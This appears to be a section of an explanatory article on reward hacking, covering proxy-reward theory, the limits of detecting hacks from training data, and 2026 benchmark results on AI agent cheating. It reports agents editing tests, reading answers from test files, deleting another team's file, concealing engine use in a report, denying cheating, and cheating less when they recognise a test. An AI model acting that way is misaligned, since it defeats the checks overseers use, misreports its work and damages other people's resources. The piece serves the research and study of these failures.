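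Without further assumptions, no learning method can solve this. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and any state might be corrupt in any way. Whatever the robot observes, the true rewards could be the observed ones or their mirror image, with each reward $r$ replaced by $1-r$. The robot can't tell these worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both. Let $x$ be its true total over $T$ steps in the first world, where the best possible total is $B$ and the worst is $W$. In the mirror world its total is $T-x$ and the best possible is $T-W$. Its shortfalls from the best are

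$$B - x \quad\text{and}\quad (T-W)-(T-x) = x - W$$

These add up to $B-W$, so at least one of them is at least half of $B-W$. The worst possible policy has a shortfall of $B-W$, so in the worst case even the cleverest agent can do no better than halve that shortfall. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

The solution is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in another state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, only the stuck sensor reports on its own desk. If cameras at other desks also show whether anyone there receives coffee, the agent can compare the false reading with true ones. Suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt and at least $2q+1$ states report on each state. The majority of reports on each state is then always right, so the agent can learn the true rewards. With one corrupt desk, three reports on each desk are enough.

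Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback and use it to compare proposals. They judge two safest: learning values from stories, where an agent can read about a situation without being in it, and semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where a careful evaluator scores only some of the states. However, the argument holds only if the number of corrupt states is limited. If an agent can corrupt the cameras as well as the sensor, false readings can outnumber true ones.

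The model treats every false reward alike, but the remedy depends on whether the robot exploits a gap in the scoring or tampers with the scorer. A sensor that weighs the cup would stop the robot from earning reward for empty cups, but not if the robot can press on the sensor. To prevent tampering, the designer has to put the scorer out of the robot's reach. Coding agents can likewise exploit a gap by writing a program that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs, or tamper by editing the tests.

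### How true and proxy reward separate

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the true reward changes as a learned one is optimised. Collecting human judgments at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimised language models against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

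They plotted both against the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the starting one. For each answer, compare how likely the trained model $\pi$ is to give it with how likely the starting model $\pi_0$ was, and take the logarithm of the ratio. The KL divergence is the average over the trained model's answers:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

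A model that hasn't changed has a divergence of 0. A model that now always gives an answer it used to give 1% of the time has a divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tested *best-of-N*, which samples $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$ and returns to its starting value at $d = 4$.

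A small calculation reproduces this shape. Developers usually subtract $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the reward, and the policy that maximises the difference has a simple form:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are good (true and proxy reward both 1), 49% are bad (both 0), and 1% are bad but contain something the reward model overrates (true reward 0, proxy reward 2). At the start, the proxy looks excellent because its correlation with the true reward is 0.92.

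| Penalty $\lambda$ | KL divergence | Overrated answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 12% | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 3.04 | 75% | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.58 | 99.8% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces bad answers with good ones. But by $\lambda = 0.2$ the true reward has fallen below its starting value, which is reward hacking even by the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

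Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive exact limits for this setting. The largest possible gain in whatever reward the developer optimises is

$$\lambda\,\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) + \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]$$

Earlier work had only an upper bound that grows with the square root of the KL divergence. The change in *true* reward equals the covariance, computed on the starting model's answers, between the true reward and the weight $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ scaled to average 1. Developers can therefore estimate this change before training if they can score a sample of answers accurately. As $\lambda$ shrinks, nearly all the weight falls on the answers with the highest proxy scores, so the change depends on the true rewards of those few answers rather than on how well the proxy correlates with true reward over all answers.

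From this they prove that the gap between training on the true reward and training on the proxy can grow exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\lambda$. In the example, the proxy scores the overrated answers 2 points too high, which multiplies their weight by $e^{2/\lambda}$. That factor is about 7 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\lambda = 0.2$.

Averaging several reward models reduces the gap if their errors are unbiased. Suppose one model gives the overrated answers 2 and three others correctly give them 0. The average is then 0.5, below the 1 for a good answer, so harder optimisation makes good answers more common. If all four models share the error, averaging does not reduce the gap.

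Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared training methods on safety and summarisation tasks. Best-of-N came close to the theoretical limit, but GRPO and two other common training methods gained much less reward for the same divergence. Better algorithms could close that gap, but they would gain more proxy reward even if the proxy is wrong.

A KL penalty protects against errors in the proxy reward only if very large errors are rare enough. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as its size grows. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved in 2024 that if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than that model.

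Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds $M$ is $1/M^2$. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A model that gives such an answer once in a thousand times gains at least 1,000 in average reward, but its KL divergence is only about $0.001 \times \log(10^9) \approx 0.02$, because 99.9% of its behaviour is unchanged. If scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.2. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty does raise true quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, so the theorem's warning applies more to other sources of reward than to those models.

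### What the training record can't reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the data from training generally can't show developers when the true reward begins to fall, so they can't use it to decide when to stop. The paper studies a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones, called *hacks*. Let $p$ be the share of answers the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Training pushes $p$ up, but the share of answers that are correct is $p(1-q)$, which can fall if $q$ also rises. For example, if $p$ rises from 50% to 80% while $q$ rises from 10% to 50%, the measured reward rises but the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 40%.

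Whether $q$ grows depends on how the model's parameters link the three kinds of answer. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions of parameter change that most increase the log-probability of good answers, hacks and rejected answers. Then $q$ grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive when learning to prefer good answers to rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to good answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so hacks can make further hacks more likely.

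The training record can't show whether any accepted answers are hacks. Suppose the same training happens in two worlds, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are hacks. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the model receives the same updates and produces the same answers, and the records are identical. A detector that relies on the record therefore reports hacks as often in the first world as in the second. Even a developer who knows that hacks exist can't guarantee to identify them, because for any accepted answer and any method of guessing, some possibility consistent with the verifier makes the guess wrong at least half the time. Nor can any correction based on the record alone guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, because the record would be the same if the hacks and the correct answers were swapped. This limit also applies to a KL penalty.

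The theorem covers every logically possible pattern of right and wrong answers. In practice, a reviewer who sees a program that prints the expected outputs instead of computing them knows it is a hack, because understanding the task gives the reviewer extra information about correctness. The theorem does rule out reliable detection from reward curves, probabilities and gradients alone, however complete the logs.

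Moya and colleagues therefore add *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Each audit rules out every possibility that disagrees with its result. Their method uses the audited answers to correct each update, and they prove that if the correction outweighs the verifier's pull towards hacks, hacks become rarer and correct answers more common. In a test on a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and auditing only some of the answers reversed the decline. Like Everitt's decoupled feedback, audits work because they bypass the faulty scorer, but each one takes as much work as finding out whether the answer is really correct.

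Monitors that take fewer resources to run provide some of the same information, but models can learn to evade them, so a monitor that works well at the start of training may miss hacks by the end. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Hu and colleagues give this as the reason for their method, GRAFT, which isolates the updates that come from detected hacks instead of penalising the hacks.

### Whether a small error is catastrophic

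Some theorists argue that a slightly wrong objective leads to disaster once an agent is capable enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
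| First train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values are right in three states out of four, but optimising them perfectly causes the crash. Cross and colleagues call a proxy *catastrophic* if optimising it without limit drives the value to people down to its lowest level. If people rate no state as perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic with only one state wrong. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so a designer would have to get all of them right to rule out catastrophe. Perfect states add some protection. If 100 settings are perfect, a catastrophic proxy needs 101 errors, because it must underrate all 100 and overrate a terrible one. When states vary continuously, catastrophic proxies exist however strict the test.

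These theorems are about whether such a proxy exists, not how likely a designer is to end up with one. Suppose the agent is wrong about one of the four states, chosen at random, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. The chance of a catastrophic proxy is only 2.5%, because the error must fall on the crash and the false value must exceed 0.9.

But random errors become more dangerous as the number of states grows. Suppose a proxy is wrong about 1% of a thousand states, gives each of those ten a random value between 0 and 1, and the best real option is worth 0.9. The chance that at least one of the ten looks better than that option is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$. With ten thousand states it is practically certain. The same selection effect makes Q-learning overestimate the value of its best-looking action. The harm depends on what a randomly chosen state is like, since the agent may only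 miss a better option if most states are tolerable but causes a disaster if most are terrible.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* compares an agent that acts without any information, such as a robot with an untrained network, with an expert agent that optimises a random objective. The untrained robot falls over and does no harm, while the expert agent changes the world into something people would hardly recognise. The paper defines a catastrophe as an outcome much worse than the untrained robot's. It concludes that a sufficiently capable agent will cause one under almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. A human choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, so a million comparisons provide at most a million bits.

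The conclusion assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the exact maximum of its objective. It also assumes that the objective stays fixed and that, given what the designer wants, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment, so she can't have written it with this environment's loopholes in mind. Developers who watch an agent and revise its reward break these last two assumptions. Even people who make this argument accept that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign and that changing the objective usually resolves them. That works as long as people notice the failure and can still correct it. If a grid-control agent passes its simulation tests by disabling fault reporting, people might neither notice the failure nor still be able to correct it.

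Both papers recommend limiting optimisation. One optimiser that Cross and colleagues consider has the same formula as KL-penalised training, with optimising power $k = 1/\lambda$. The average value to people at the junction starts at 0.50 with random switch settings, then drops to 0.26 at $k = 10$ and 0.006 at $k = 50$. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, with the right limit on capability, the agent can be both safe and useful, as it was in the middle rows of the table of overrated answers.

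Another way to limit optimisation is a *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from the best-looking share of actions instead of always taking the best-looking one. In the example of the 50 desks, a robot that picks from the top five would go to the stuck sensor a fifth of the time instead of always. But when every sensor works, it would also pass up the best desk four-fifths of the time.

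### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, news coverage reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

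| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Rates vary too widely for one number to describe "current models", and they depend almost as much on the test as on the model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covers 13 mostly older models, found rates from 0% to 13.9% on tasks that offered shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the evaluation code.

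Cybersecurity tasks produce much higher rates of cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on such tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), written for the security company Dreadnode, covers 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. Under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. To cheat, they searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files.

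How often agents cheat also depends on what they see other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams of agents from six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Of those that saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate among agents working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agents behave in a team.

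Low rates could also mean that models recognise tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task designed to tempt models. The rate dropped to 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line only lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. The tests took a couple of days and covered few tasks, but they are a reason not to treat Gray Swan's 4.1% as the rate in everyday use. On a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gives the two models the same score.

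### Whether the instruction was at fault

Calling an action a cheat assumes that the model could tell what the task allowed. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) tested this assumption on a known case. OpenAI's Astra was told that the test measured "your ability to play chess" against a top chess program, and that only a win would score. A chess engine was available on the same computer. Astra used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

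Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. The next version of the prompt linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short file that defined it as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. The file didn't mention engines. Astra read the file first in every run, played all five games without the engine and lost them all. Five games is a small sample, but a model that still used the engine most of the time would almost never go five games without it.

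Hoang then tried 41 other wordings and ran the most promising ones ten times each. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" in the prompt, without any file, reduced engine use to 1 game in 10. With a file that said only "Your own knowledge.", the rate was 3 in 10.

The results support Hoang's view that the original test didn't catch a model knowingly breaking a rule. They don't quite prove it, because a linked definition of an everyday phrase is unusual in a prompt and may have alerted Astra that someone was checking for engine use. The version without a file is better evidence because changing two words was much less likely to alert Astra.

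Unclear instructions can't explain every case. Kouremetis's strictest prompt listed the forbidden methods and included a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed challenges by cheating, and some moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes an older test in which a model hacked its reward in 80% of runs. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat" and rose to 95% when it asked for methods the designer had likely intended.

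Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, objects that an assistant is dangerous if it does what people mean only when they phrase the request precisely enough. Because the failure was already known, Hoang could search for a wording that avoided it. Someone giving an agent a new task has to choose the words before finding out which shortcut they forgot to exclude.
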